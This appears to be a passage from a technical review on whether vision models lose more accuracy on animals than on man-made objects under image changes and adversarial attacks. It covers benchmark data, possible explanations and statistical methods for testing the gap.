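But the Gini coefficients in the same tables show the opposite trend, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The two measures give opposite results because class scores in the high-scoring networks are further apart but all much higher. Class scores run from 0.047 to 0.158 in Wu2020, which has the smallest range, and from 0.335 to 0.654 in AugWRN_ext. The range in AugWRN_ext is nearly three times as large, but even its weakest class scores twice as high as the strongest in Wu2020, so the smaller range is a poor reason to prefer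 Wu2020.

The average score is also a doubtful measure of robustness because it depends on how confident a network is. Wu2020 resisted RobustBench's attacks on 73.7% of images and Augustin2020 on 72.9%, yet their average scores were 0.105 and 0.488. Shah and colleagues rescaled the confidences of all the networks by the same setting, chosen to make the ranking by score match the ranking by ordinary accuracy as closely as possible. This reduced the highest average from six times the lowest to twice the lowest. Wu2020's small range is therefore at least partly due to low confidence.

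Using accuracy under attack instead of the average score weakens both correlations but doesn't reverse them, giving rank correlations of about +0.60 with the range and −0.67 with the Gini coefficient. Among the five ImageNet networks, higher accuracy under attack comes with a larger range and a smaller Gini coefficient without exception. Their ranges, between 1.13 and 1.23, are close to the highest possible value of 1.25, so the range barely distinguishes them.

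The claim therefore holds for differences in percentage points but not for relative differences. It also doesn't contradict Benz and colleagues, because they compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one. All the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks here had some defence against attacks, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker defences.

The penalised score has the same problem because it subtracts half of the range. On CIFAR-10, it moves Augustin2020 from second place to fifth and Wu2020 from 16th to 14th. On ImageNet, it is negative for all five networks.

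### How precise the class scores are

A class score is a mean over a limited number of images. Shah and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean, to calculate an error bound. With *n* images per class and *K* classes, all the class scores are within

√(π × log(2*K*/0.05) / (4*n*))

of their true values at the same time, with a probability of at least 95%. For CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the bound is √(π × 5.99 / 4,000) = 0.07. For ImageNet, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, it is √(π × 10.60 / 200) = 0.41.

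The errors in two scores can go in opposite directions, so a difference between two classes has to exceed twice the bound, or about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, to show that the classes differ in robustness. In AugWRN_ext, the 0.32 gap between automobiles and cats is large enough, but the 0.10 gap between deer and cats is not. In Wu2020, Gowal2020 and Ding_MMA, the gap between the highest and lowest class scores is below 0.14, so the bound doesn't rule out that all ten classes are equally robust.

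Group averages are more precise because groups contain more images than single classes. For the 4,000 vehicle and 6,000 animal images of CIFAR-10, the same formula with *K* = 2 gives errors of about 0.03 and 0.02. The gap of 0.15 between the groups in AugWRN_ext is therefore much too large to be due to sampling error.

On ImageNet, two classes would have to differ by more than 0.82 for the bound to establish a difference. All five ranges exceed this, so the networks' class scores do differ. But the bound doesn't identify the weakest class, because a class with a measured score of zero could have a true score of up to 0.41, about the average of the five networks. The true error is probably much smaller, since the inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. Even so, it is risky to name one class out of 1,000 as the weakest from 50 images.

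### Extra training images don't help every class equally

Altering training images, as adversarial training does, can reduce accuracy far more for one class than for the others. Adding new images can also affect classes unevenly. Shah and colleagues scored both AugWRN_ext and an earlier version without the "ext", which apparently stands for extra training images. The version with "ext" averaged 0.526, compared with 0.483 for the earlier one, and scored higher on nine of the ten classes. Scores rose by more than 0.09 each for dogs, cats and airplanes, but fell by 0.03 for frogs.

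Two of the networks listed under Rebuffi can be compared in a similar way. One was trained on additional images made by a diffusion model, and the other is again marked "extra". The "extra" network scored 0.08 higher on average, but only 0.01 higher on frogs. As in the previous pair, frogs benefited least, although both frog differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a third pair, listed under Gowal, frogs gained 0.34 and cats benefited least, with a gain of 0.23. Networks in a pair may also differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the images. They do show why a higher average after augmentation doesn't prove that every class has improved.

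### Giving weak classes more weight in training

Benz and colleagues tried to even out accuracy across classes by changing how much each class counts in training. All classes start with a weight of 1. After every pass through the training images, a class's weight rises by 0.05 if its accuracy is at or below the average and falls by 0.05 if it is above.

| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | Weakest class, compared with average |
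| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 92.9% → 91.1% | −9 → less than −3 points |
| Adversarial training, unchanged images | 78.9% → 75.0% | about −30 → −10 points |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 48.8% → 40.2% | about −30 → −15 points |

The method worked best on unchanged images. Under attack, the gap between accuracy on cats and average accuracy shrank by about 15 points, but accuracy on cats rose by only about 7. More than half of the apparent improvement came from a fall in the average. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would miss that most of the other classes had become less robust.

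Favouring a single important class can be even more expensive. An evaluator of a driving system might care most about pedestrians, for example. Benz and colleagues tested the idea on cats, again with normal training, by fixing their weight and leaving the other classes at 1:

| Weight of cats | Accuracy on cats | Average of the other nine classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 91.5% |
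| 20 | 84.6% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 56.9% |

Up to a weight of 20, accuracy on cats rose by less than a point, while accuracy on the other classes fell by more than four. At a weight of 100, the network recognised nearly all the cats but little more than half of everything else. It was probably overusing the label "cat", as happened with "frog" under noise.

Later methods are more elaborate. Shah and colleagues describe one by Wei and colleagues (2023) that adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class, and one by Li and Liu (2023) that directly optimises robustness on the worst class. They also list newer work by Amerehi and Healy (2025) on gaps in adversarial training and by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who use margins to reduce differences between classes. These methods change how a network learns, so they don't help evaluate one that is already trained.

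Balancing the training examples can improve a vision-language model's accuracy on unchanged photographs. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species. It was right nearly 90% of the time for some species and about 30% for others, which is worse than guessing. After they fine-tuned it on equal numbers of images and questions for every species, it did well on all of them. They didn't test whether its sensitivity to image changes also became more even across species.

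### What corruption benchmarks for vision-language models report

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the largest of the recent corruption benchmarks discussed here. It tests 11 open-weight models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on 133 image changes that vary in kind and strength. The paper breaks down its main results by corruption, strength, model and question set, but not by object category.

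The models were most sensitive to changes that distort an image's spatial structure. On the more visual of two question sets, a low level of glass blur, which moves nearby pixels around, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3. A drastic change in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points. How strong a change looks to people is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model, and comparing bears under one corruption with hammers under another would be meaningless even if both corruptions were labelled "low".

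Saxena and colleagues also asked the same questions without any image. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on the more visual set, but by only 11.9 on the other set, which requires more reasoning. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the reasoning set, less than half the drop on the visual set. As a share of what the image contributed, however, the drop was larger on the reasoning set, about 35% compared with 22%. Object categories could differ in the same way. If a model can guess the answers about animals from the text of the questions, it will lose few points when the animals are blurred, however poorly it recognizes them. A comparison between categories therefore needs a test without images for each category.

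Saxena and colleagues recommend making models more robust by training them on flipped, stretched and resampled images. Their results don't separate animals from objects, so it is unclear whether this training would help with both equally.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on images that can mislead them without a pixel-level attack. One set had wrong labels written on the objects, another contained unusually difficult photographs, and a third came from an image generator given odd prompts, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. They report results by image set and model family. The generated set contains ten animal classes and no man-made objects, so there is no comparable result for objects to set against CLIP's accuracy of only 38.25% on it.

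Jia and colleagues also found that CLIP models trained to resist adversarial perturbations did worse than ordinary CLIP on the difficult photographs and on objects with misleading labels. Training against one kind of image change can make a model more sensitive to another, so evaluators can't assume that a model that recognizes a class under attack will also recognize it under other changes.

### Birds compared with everyday classes, and with aircraft

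Yu and colleagues do compare sets of classes under the same kind of attack. They took the image networks of several models and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each network's output. They then attacked the images and measured accuracy on 200 bird species and on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday classes:

| Image network | Everyday classes | Points lost | Bird species | Points lost |
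| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-CLIP | 93.1% → 50.8% | 42 | 89.0% → 24.9% | 64 |
| CoCa | 86.9% → 52.2% | 35 | 79.9% → 23.4% | 56 |
| DINOv2 | 93.4% → 42.4% | 51 | 91.6% → 25.9% | 66 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8% → 72.2% | 18 | 88.8% → 73.9% | 15 |

In three of the four networks, accuracy fell 15 to 22 points more on birds than on the everyday classes, from fairly similar starting levels. This compares narrow labels with broad ones, not animals with man-made objects, because CIFAR-100 contains both animals and objects. CIFAR-100 images are also tiny, so an attack may affect them differently from the larger bird photographs.

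The fourth network lost slightly less on birds, so narrow labels don't always make a network more sensitive to attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on the carefully labelled ImageNet made the fourth network more robust.

A comparison with aircraft is more useful, because the labels are narrow in both groups. It covers 200 bird species and 100 types of aircraft, and tests the whole model as well as its image network. These are the losses of Qwen2.5-VL, a model from 2025, in percentage points:

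| Image change and test | Birds | Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest blur, linear probe | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Strongest blur, multiple choice | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| Strongest blur, yes or no | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| Noise in 10% of pixels, linear probe | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| Noise in 10% of pixels, multiple choice | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Noise in 10% of pixels, yes or no | 3.2 | 9.2 |

Birds are more sensitive to both changes when measured with the linear probe, but aircraft are more sensitive when measured by the model's own answers. This is partly because the two groups start from different accuracies. On unchanged images, the model correctly answered 89.6% of the yes-or-no questions about aircraft but only 71.5% of those about birds. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy on birds had much less room to fall. With the probe, accuracy started at 85.6% for birds and 62.1% for aircraft, so it could fall further for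 birds.

The probe and the written answers also measure different things. In *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe on the image network of LLaVA-NeXT 7B identified the breed of 90.4% of dogs in unchanged photographs, while the model's written answers were right only 31.0% of the time. The gap was small on broad classes, with 97.3% for the probe and 94.1% for the answers. If a model's answers already fail to reflect much of what its image network detects, blurring the image may damage the network's output without changing the answers much.

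Colour changes gave a more consistent result. Yu and colleagues altered the colours of dogs and flowers but not the background. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 6.6 points for dog breeds (from 96.7%) and by 12.6 points for flower species (from 95.7%). InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5 also lost more accuracy on flowers, and all three models did the same in the yes-or-no test. Dogs and flowers are both living things with narrow labels, so comparing natural with man-made classes would not reveal this difference.

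## Why categories might differ

A vision model's sensitivity to image changes could differ between animals and man-made objects because of the objects themselves, the list of labels, the training photographs, or some combination of these. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few experiments have varied one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

### Sofas in any fabric and cats in any pose

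Baker and colleagues suggested three explanations for their 2018 results. One is that networks learn to give texture little weight for man-made objects because the materials vary. Leopards all have similar fur, but a network may train on sofas in hundreds of fabrics. No single fabric then predicts the label "sofa", so the network has to use something else, such as the armrests.

If this is right, networks should rely more on surface texture when it is constant within a category, whether or not the category is an animal. They should depend heavily on the surface of golf balls, which all have dimples, and less on the coats of domestic cats, which vary a lot. Bath towels, which vary in colour but not in pile, fit this prediction. Burgert and colleagues found that recognition of bath towels depended unusually heavily on texture, though one example is weak evidence.

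The ImageNet competitions of 2012 to 2014 provide some indirect evidence. Russakovsky and colleagues had people rate how much texture each class has. The best entries were right on 94.6% of photographs of classes with a little texture and 90.5% of those with none, and the difference was still significant among man-made objects alone. So the networks probably made some use of the surfaces of man-made objects. But the ratings measured the amount of texture, while the explanation depends on how much texture varies within a class, such as from one sofa to the next.

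The 2018 texture-filled silhouettes don't test this explanation either, because Baker and colleagues grouped them by shape. Grouping them by texture would show whether leopard fur influences a network's answer more than sofa fabric does.

Baker and colleagues' second suggestion is that the difference arises because animals bend. A cat's outline changes completely when it curls up, while a hammer's changes only with the viewpoint, so a network may gain little from learning the outlines of cats. If this is right, networks should recognise the silhouettes of stiff animals, such as tortoises and beetles, about as well as those of tools, and should do badly on soft man-made objects, such as socks and plastic bags.

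Comparing animals with man-made objects can't isolate the effect of deformability, because most animals are deformable and most man-made objects are rigid. Russakovsky and colleagues had people label every ImageNet class as rigid or deformable, and the labels had a correlation of 0.72 with whether the class was natural or man-made. Accuracy was higher overall for deformable classes (95.7%) than for rigid ones (93.2%), but among man-made objects there was no significant difference (91.8% for deformable classes and 92.3% for rigid ones).

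Bending therefore made little difference to accuracy on ordinary photographs. It might still matter for silhouettes, because they hide the fur that a network could otherwise use to recognise a curled-up cat. Applying the same ratings to silhouette results would be an easy way to test this.

### Parts that give an object away

Baker and colleagues' most developed explanation is that networks use only local shape, which identifies tools better than animals. The claw of a hammer, the curve of a French horn and the long tubes of a trombone each narrow the possibilities a great deal. Most animals have similar legs, ears and tails, and differ more in their proportions, such as neck length relative to the body. Some animal parts are more distinctive, such as the horns of a ram and the legs of a flamingo.

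Rams and flamingos help to test whether pose or local shape makes some silhouettes harder for models to recognize. They change pose like other animals, so if pose is the problem, their silhouettes should be as hard as a bear's. If local shape matters more, their silhouettes should be much easier, and man-made objects without a distinctive part, such as a rectangular monitor, should be hard.

VGG-19's mistakes fit the local-shape explanation. It mistook the silhouette of an electric guitar for a shovel, a hatchet or an assault rifle. Its top answer for the outline of a coffee mug was "sunglass", perhaps because the handle curves like a glasses frame. It also handled silhouettes with scrambled parts, but only one of those was an animal, so this is little evidence about the gap between the groups.

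Adding a sawtooth edge to every silhouette would be a more direct test. If networks recognise hammers by small pieces of contour, the jagged edge should remove most of the hammers' advantage over bears, but if they use the overall outline, the advantage should remain.

The gap should also be smaller in networks that use the arrangement of parts, but researchers disagree about how well any network does so. Changes meant to make networks more brain-like did not give them this ability, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), a news report on Baker and Elder's study. Elder speculates that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories. The best CLIP-type networks have since distinguished many pairs of animals made from the same tiles, but *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as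 an open question whether any current design perceives whole shapes as people do.

### Near neighbours

A classifier changes its answer when the score of another class overtakes that of the right one. This is more likely if many classes look alike, and ImageNet has 118 classes of dog. Suppose that after some blurring, each similar class has a chance *q* of overtaking the right one, independently of the others. With *n* similar classes, the chance that at least one does so is

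P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 2%, P is 2% with one similar class, 33% with 20 and 91% with 117. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because real dog breeds are neither equally similar nor independent, but they show how a small change that is harmless for hammers could be serious for terriers.

If crowding causes the errors, the wrong answers should be close neighbours of the right one, such as one terrier breed for another, whereas if local shape causes them, the wrong answers can be anything with similar edges. Crowding therefore has difficulty explaining why VGG-19 labelled a bear "warplane". Kubilius and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in their silhouettes, including "grasshopper" for a bee and "whistle" for a lion.

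The best evidence for crowding comes from a training experiment. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50s on random crops of ImageNet photographs, enlarged to a standard size. Stronger cropping, which allowed smaller crops, raised average accuracy on whole photographs but lowered it for some classes. For example, accuracy on "barn spider" was 47% with the strongest cropping and 63% with a much milder version.

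Among the most affected classes, Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that had increased:

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar objects with different names | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for practically the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

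Cropping often harmed one class through its effect on a related class. A small crop of a car photograph may show only a wheel but is still labelled "car", so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". Balestriero and colleagues had earlier tried to help the harmed classes by turning off cropping for them, but in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests this lowered average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened cropping for the 50 classes to which the network had wrongly assigned the most additional images, accuracy on the harmed classes rose to 56.3%, while the average over all classes fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

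This is strong evidence that a class can lose accuracy because of changes to the classes around it. It doesn't show that crowding makes animals more sensitive, because Kirichenko and colleagues changed the training images and tested on unchanged ones. They also left animals out of the confusion analysis because narrow animal classes contain more labelling errors. All the confusions in the table involve man-made objects, so crowding is not confined to animals.

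Labelling errors also exaggerated the losses. With corrected labels that allow several right answers per image, the 50 worst-affected classes lost an average of 1 point instead of 5. The barn spider class even did best with the strongest cropping.

### "Norfolk terrier" and "dog"

A related explanation is that specific labels depend on small details that an image change can remove. A Norfolk terrier looks much like a Norwich terrier, except that its ears fold over. Blur can hide the fold while leaving the animal recognizable as a dog.

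The table shows how the score depends on the label. It gives invented results for one classifier on 100 photographs of Norfolk terriers and 100 of hammers, before and after the same blur:

| Top answer | Terriers, unchanged | Terriers, blurred | Hammers, unchanged | Hammers, blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact class | 80 | 45 | 85 | 70 |
| Another dog, or another tool | 19 | 49 | 5 | 12 |
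| Anything else | 1 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

When only the exact label counts as correct, changing the images lowers accuracy by 35 points for terriers and 15 for hammers, so terriers seem much more sensitive. If any breed counts as "dog" and any tool as "tool", the same answers give a drop of 5 points for terriers (99% to 94%) and 8 for hammers (90% to 82%).

The broad score has its own bias, because a classifier that guessed at random among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would choose some kind of dog 11.8% of the time but would rarely choose a tool. "Tool" is also a broader category than "dog", since tools look less alike than dogs do.

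Crowding and label detail usually occur together, but removing all other dog breeds from the list of possible answers can separate their effects. If crowding caused the errors, the network should now recognize blurred Norfolk terriers about as easily as blurred hammers. If the network had learned to depend on the breed's folded ears, it might still fail, because even "teddy bear" could score higher when blur hides them. Retraining the network with "dog" as the only dog label should help in either case.

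Some studies suggest that how detailed the training labels are affects what a network learns. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* argues that training on separate dog breeds, without a general "dog" label, distorts the network's representations. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) reports that training with broad labels made convolutional networks more robust. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a similar benefit in newer models after researchers adjusted them to match human judgements of similarity at several levels of detail. But this adjustment changes more than the labels, and none of these results shows that broad labels reduce the gap between animals and objects.

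People also find broad categories easier. According to *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, they can tell that an image shows an animal sooner than they can tell it shows a bird, probably because coarse visual information is enough for the broader category. But narrow labels don't depend only on fine detail. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, networks that first learned broad categories partly from blurred images were later better at ImageNet's narrow labels too.

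### Savannahs, side views and the number of photographs

Silhouettes usually remove the background as well as the object's surface detail. Kubilius and colleagues speculate that networks may give too much weight to the savannah when they recognise lions, which would make a lion on a white page unusually hard to recognise. One could test this by first putting the lion on white with its fur intact, then turning it black. If most of the accuracy disappears at the first step, the savannah was the important cue. If it disappears only at the second, the background can't be the main cause.

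Networks can use backgrounds to classify images. Baker and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks classified images better than chance after the object had been removed. The clearest examples in the ImageNet competitions are man-made. Russakovsky and colleagues compared classes by the real-world size of the objects. The best entries correctly named 96.4% of very large objects, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, but correctly located only 73.4% of them, compared with 82.4% of large objects, such as lions and schooners. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that very large objects tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help a network name them but not locate them. Reliance on background could therefore make networks more sensitive to image changes in some man-made classes than in lions.

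Typical views may matter too. If photographers usually show hammers from the side, a hammer's silhouette will look much like the hammers in the training photographs. A bear walking towards the camera, however, has a very different outline from a bear in profile. If typical views explain the difference between these categories, networks should do about as badly on hammers drawn end-on as on bears drawn from the front.

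The number of training images is easier to check. ImageNet classes average about 1,280 images each, and dogs are split into many classes by breed, so a network trains on roughly 150,000 images of dogs but only about 1,280 of hammers. A shortage of images can't explain why networks would be more sensitive to changes in dog images, although there could still be too few to learn each breed well. Nor can a shortage explain the gap between cats and automobiles in CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

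Class size may have a smaller effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that 104 ImageNet classes have fewer training images than the rest, and that strong cropping severely affected 21% of these. Their lists of affected classes contain at most 100 classes, or 10% of ImageNet, so small classes appear on them at least twice as often as expected by chance. If only non-animal classes could appear on the lists, however, the share expected by chance could be as high as 17%.

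The variety of images in a category is harder to measure than their number. A network may learn less about hammers from a thousand similar photographs than from a hundred varied ones. One could train a network on fewer and less varied images of hammers and see whether it becomes as sensitive to changes in them as it is to changes in images of bears.

### Animals and objects inside a network

A network trained on ImageNet never gets the label "animal", but it could still learn to treat animals and man-made objects as two groups. Testing this requires images in which shape doesn't reveal the category. Kubilius and colleagues used 54 photographs from six categories, three natural and three man-made, with nine matching shapes in each. They compared GoogLeNet's outputs for every pair of images and found that the network separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, even though it had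 no label for 31 of the 54 objects.

Their correlations with human category judgements were similar when they used only silhouettes, so the division didn't depend on surface texture. Overall shape was also matched, so smaller pieces of contour may have carried the information, which would fit the local-shape explanation.

In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used the same 54 images and added a set of 32 divided into animals and non-animals. Half of each group is elongated and half rounded, so a slug resembles a wooden spoon and a guinea pig resembles a squash. They first checked that a simple program couldn't use coarse image features to tell animals from non-animals. It classified the shape correctly for 87.5% of the images but the category for only 37.5%, which is worse than guessing.

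Zeman and colleagues then measured how differently each layer of four networks responded to every pair of images. They compared these differences with people's judgements of how different the objects were in shape or in category. A correlation of 1 would mean that the network and the people ranked all the pairs in the same order. On the set with animals, the correlations in the last layer they examined were:

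| Network | Shape | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Category information was near chance in most layers and peaked in the last one. The networks therefore represented the division between animals and non-animals apart from shape, but they still contained plenty of shape information. It is uncertain whether category or shape information was stronger. Kubilius and colleagues describe category as much weaker than shape on the 54 images, whereas Zeman and colleagues list category as slightly stronger in two of the same three networks.

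The division appears much earlier in ordinary photographs. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* reports that biological and non-biological objects began to separate at layer 4 of a ResNet. One likely reason is that shape, colour and background all help distinguish animals from objects unless researchers control for them.

The division between animals and objects is also fragile. In *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, Verosky and Cheung (2024) tested two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one with CLIP's method. Both could tell animals from objects of similar overall shape with 92–98% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy fell to 53–80% on images that contained only fine detail or only coarse forms.

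None of these studies compares how well networks name individual animals and individual objects after an image change. A network may represent a bear as an animal and still not recognise it as a bear. But the internal division between animals and objects makes it useful to count how many wrong answers cross it. A network that calls a bear's silhouette a dog may have lost only the details that distinguish the species, whereas "warplane" suggests that it has lost even the broad category.

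### A parallel in people

Some people with brain damage have much more trouble recognising living things than non-living ones. *Visual Categorization of Objects into Animal and Plant Classes* (Sadeghi, 2019) cites Warrington and Shallice's 1984 work on this selective loss, and a 1988 paper by Humphreys and colleagues that found living things are more alike in global shape and appearance than other things are. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, may lose the ability to name a particular animal but can still tell that it is an animal.

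One explanation is that living things are harder to tell apart, so any general brain damage affects recognition of them first. Another, which Sadeghi attributes to Caramazza and Shelton, is that the brain stores knowledge about animals and plants separately because recognising them was so important for survival. Healthy viewers may show a similar weakness when a task is hard enough. The title of a 1993 paper by Gaffan and Heywood describes "a spurious category-specific visual agnosia for living things" in normal humans and other primates.

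If living things resemble one another more, any system, brain or network, will tend to confuse them when naming them from a poor image. The parallel between brains and networks therefore gives some support to crowding and label detail as explanations. It does not suggest that networks store animals separately, since networks have no evolutionary history of hunting or avoiding animals. Similar errors can also have different causes, because brain damage changes the system while a silhouette changes the image.

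Recognizing the broad category may take little information. In Sadeghi's own experiment, a program that used only simple measurements of silhouettes told animals from plants with up to 85% accuracy. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because there were 18 animal classes and only seven plant classes, one of which was actually the nautilus, a sea animal.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

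The best test would train the same kind of network several times and change one possible cause each time. As a step in this direction, Baker and colleagues proposed training networks on images where texture and local shape don't reveal the class, but they doubted that even this would teach a network to use global shape.

Computer models of animals and tools would allow much more control than photographs. A researcher could render equally many images of every class, with natural surfaces, poses and backgrounds, and measure how much accuracy the network loses on silhouettes of each group. If animals lose more, the following changes to the training images or labels should reveal why:

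| Change in training | If this is the cause | Result on silhouettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give animals surfaces as varied as those of tools | Varied materials | Animals lose less accuracy |
| Keep every animal in one pose | Bending | Animals lose less accuracy |
| Add 20 similar kinds of hammer as separate classes | Crowding | Hammers lose more accuracy |
| Label the same images "dog" instead of by breed | Label detail or crowding | Dogs lose less accuracy |
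| Use random backgrounds and viewpoints for everything | Background or typical views | The gap shrinks |
| Use fewer and less varied images of tools | Number or variety of images | Tools lose more accuracy |

*Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* shows that it is practical to change only the labels, by retraining AlexNet on about 1.1 million ImageNet photographs, once with 19 broad categories and once with just "living thing" and "artifact". Testing such networks on silhouettes would be a good start, even without computer models. Separating the effect of label detail from that of crowding would also require testing the network with breed labels after removing the neighbouring breeds from its possible answers.

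Local shape needs a different test because it concerns what the network can use as well as what the training images contain. Every trained network should also classify silhouettes with scrambled parts and silhouettes with sawtooth edges. If the gap persisted through all the changes in training but disappeared with the sawtooth edges, local shape would be the best remaining explanation.

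## How to test whether a difference between categories is real

The experiment above makes sense only if models really lose more accuracy on animals than on man-made objects. To test this, an evaluator chooses the classes before seeing any results, makes the image change equally strong for both groups, and tests the model on changed and unchanged images of the same objects. The evaluator then estimates the difference between the two drops in accuracy and reports it with an uncertainty interval.

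### Choosing the classes in advance

Someone who has already seen a network's answers can always find a few animals on which it did badly and a few tools on which it did well. Psychologists face the same temptation to choose favorable items when they pick words or pictures for an experiment from a large pool. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (2019) describes how researchers can make even impossible outcomes statistically significant by exploiting flexible decisions about an experiment.

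The safest choice is to test every class in both groups or draw classes at random from a list. But a random draw may not represent a group the way the evaluator wants. Fifty classes drawn from ImageNet's 398 animal classes would include about 15 dogs. An evaluator interested in animals in general could instead limit dogs, and other families with many classes, to one class each. The evaluator should also fix the answer format, the number of images and the main measure before the test.

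Some researchers, including Geirhos and colleagues, keep only images that the networks already classify correctly. Both categories then start at 100% accuracy, but the network may have got some of those images right by a narrow margin, and these will be the first to fail when the image changes. If narrow margins are more common among terriers than among hammers, terriers will look more sensitive for that reason. It is usually better to keep all the images and account for starting accuracy in the analysis.

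### Making the change equally strong

One way to match the strength of an image change across categories is to use a physical measure. An evaluator could blur every object by the same fraction of its width, or smooth every surface until half of the fine variation in brightness is gone. Using the same program settings for every image isn't enough, because a five-pixel blur obscures a small beetle more than a truck that fills the picture.

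The other way is to match by human recognition. The evaluator adjusts the blur separately for each group until people name, say, 80% of the objects in both, and then tests the network on those images. This tests whether the network has more trouble with animals than people's performance would lead one to expect, whereas physical matching tests whether the same change reduces the network's accuracy more on animals.

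The two methods can disagree. Suppose that turning photographs into silhouettes costs a network 40 points on animals and 20 on man-made objects. If people lose 25 points and 5 points on the same pictures, the gap is 20 points for both, and the likely explanation is that the animal silhouettes contain less information. If people lose 5 points on each group, the information was there and the network failed to use it. (Silhouettes have no strength to adjust, so here the evaluator has to compare the gaps.)

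Human results are useful only if people make some mistakes. If they correctly name 99% of the animals and 98% of the objects, accuracy is at the ceiling for both, and one may still be much harder to recognize than the other. Showing the pictures briefly, as Doshi and colleagues did, can lower people's accuracy. People and the network should also choose from the same list of answers.

Evaluators can also have people check the pictures and remove bad ones, as Kim and colleagues did. The rule for removing a picture should depend only on people's answers. If it also depends on the network's answers, the evaluator is again choosing the result.

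### Comparing the two drops

Testing each object both changed and unchanged prevents a set of unusually awkward bears from ending up only among the silhouettes. It also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that out of *N* images, the network loses *b* (right before the change, wrong after) and gains *g* (wrong before, right after). Then

drop = (*b* − *g*) / *N*

standard error of the drop = √(*b* + *g* − (*b* − *g*)² / *N*) / *N*.

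The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having tested only some of the possible images. Here are invented results for 20 classes per group, with 50 images each:

| | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Lost | Gained | Drop | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 340 | 40 | 30 points | 1.70 |
| Man-made objects | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 240 | 40 | 20 points | 1.55 |

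The difference between the drops is 10 points. Statisticians call it the interaction between group and manipulation, because it measures how much the effect of the manipulation depends on the group. The standard error of the difference is √(1.70² + 1.55²) = 2.30, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 2.30, or 5.5 to 14.5 points. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

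Testing the two drops separately and finding that only one is significant doesn't show that they differ, though this is a common shortcut. If both drops have a standard error of 2.5 points, a drop of 6 points is significant and a drop of 4 is not, but the 2-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Single accuracies need intervals as well, and for small samples the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed accuracy *p* on *n* images and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

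(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a network recognises 35 of 50 hammers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on hammers runs from 56% to 81%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared several kinds of confidence interval for accuracy and found that Wilson's did best with 25 or fewer observations. Getting an interval only 10 percentage points wide typically took about 250 observations, and ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

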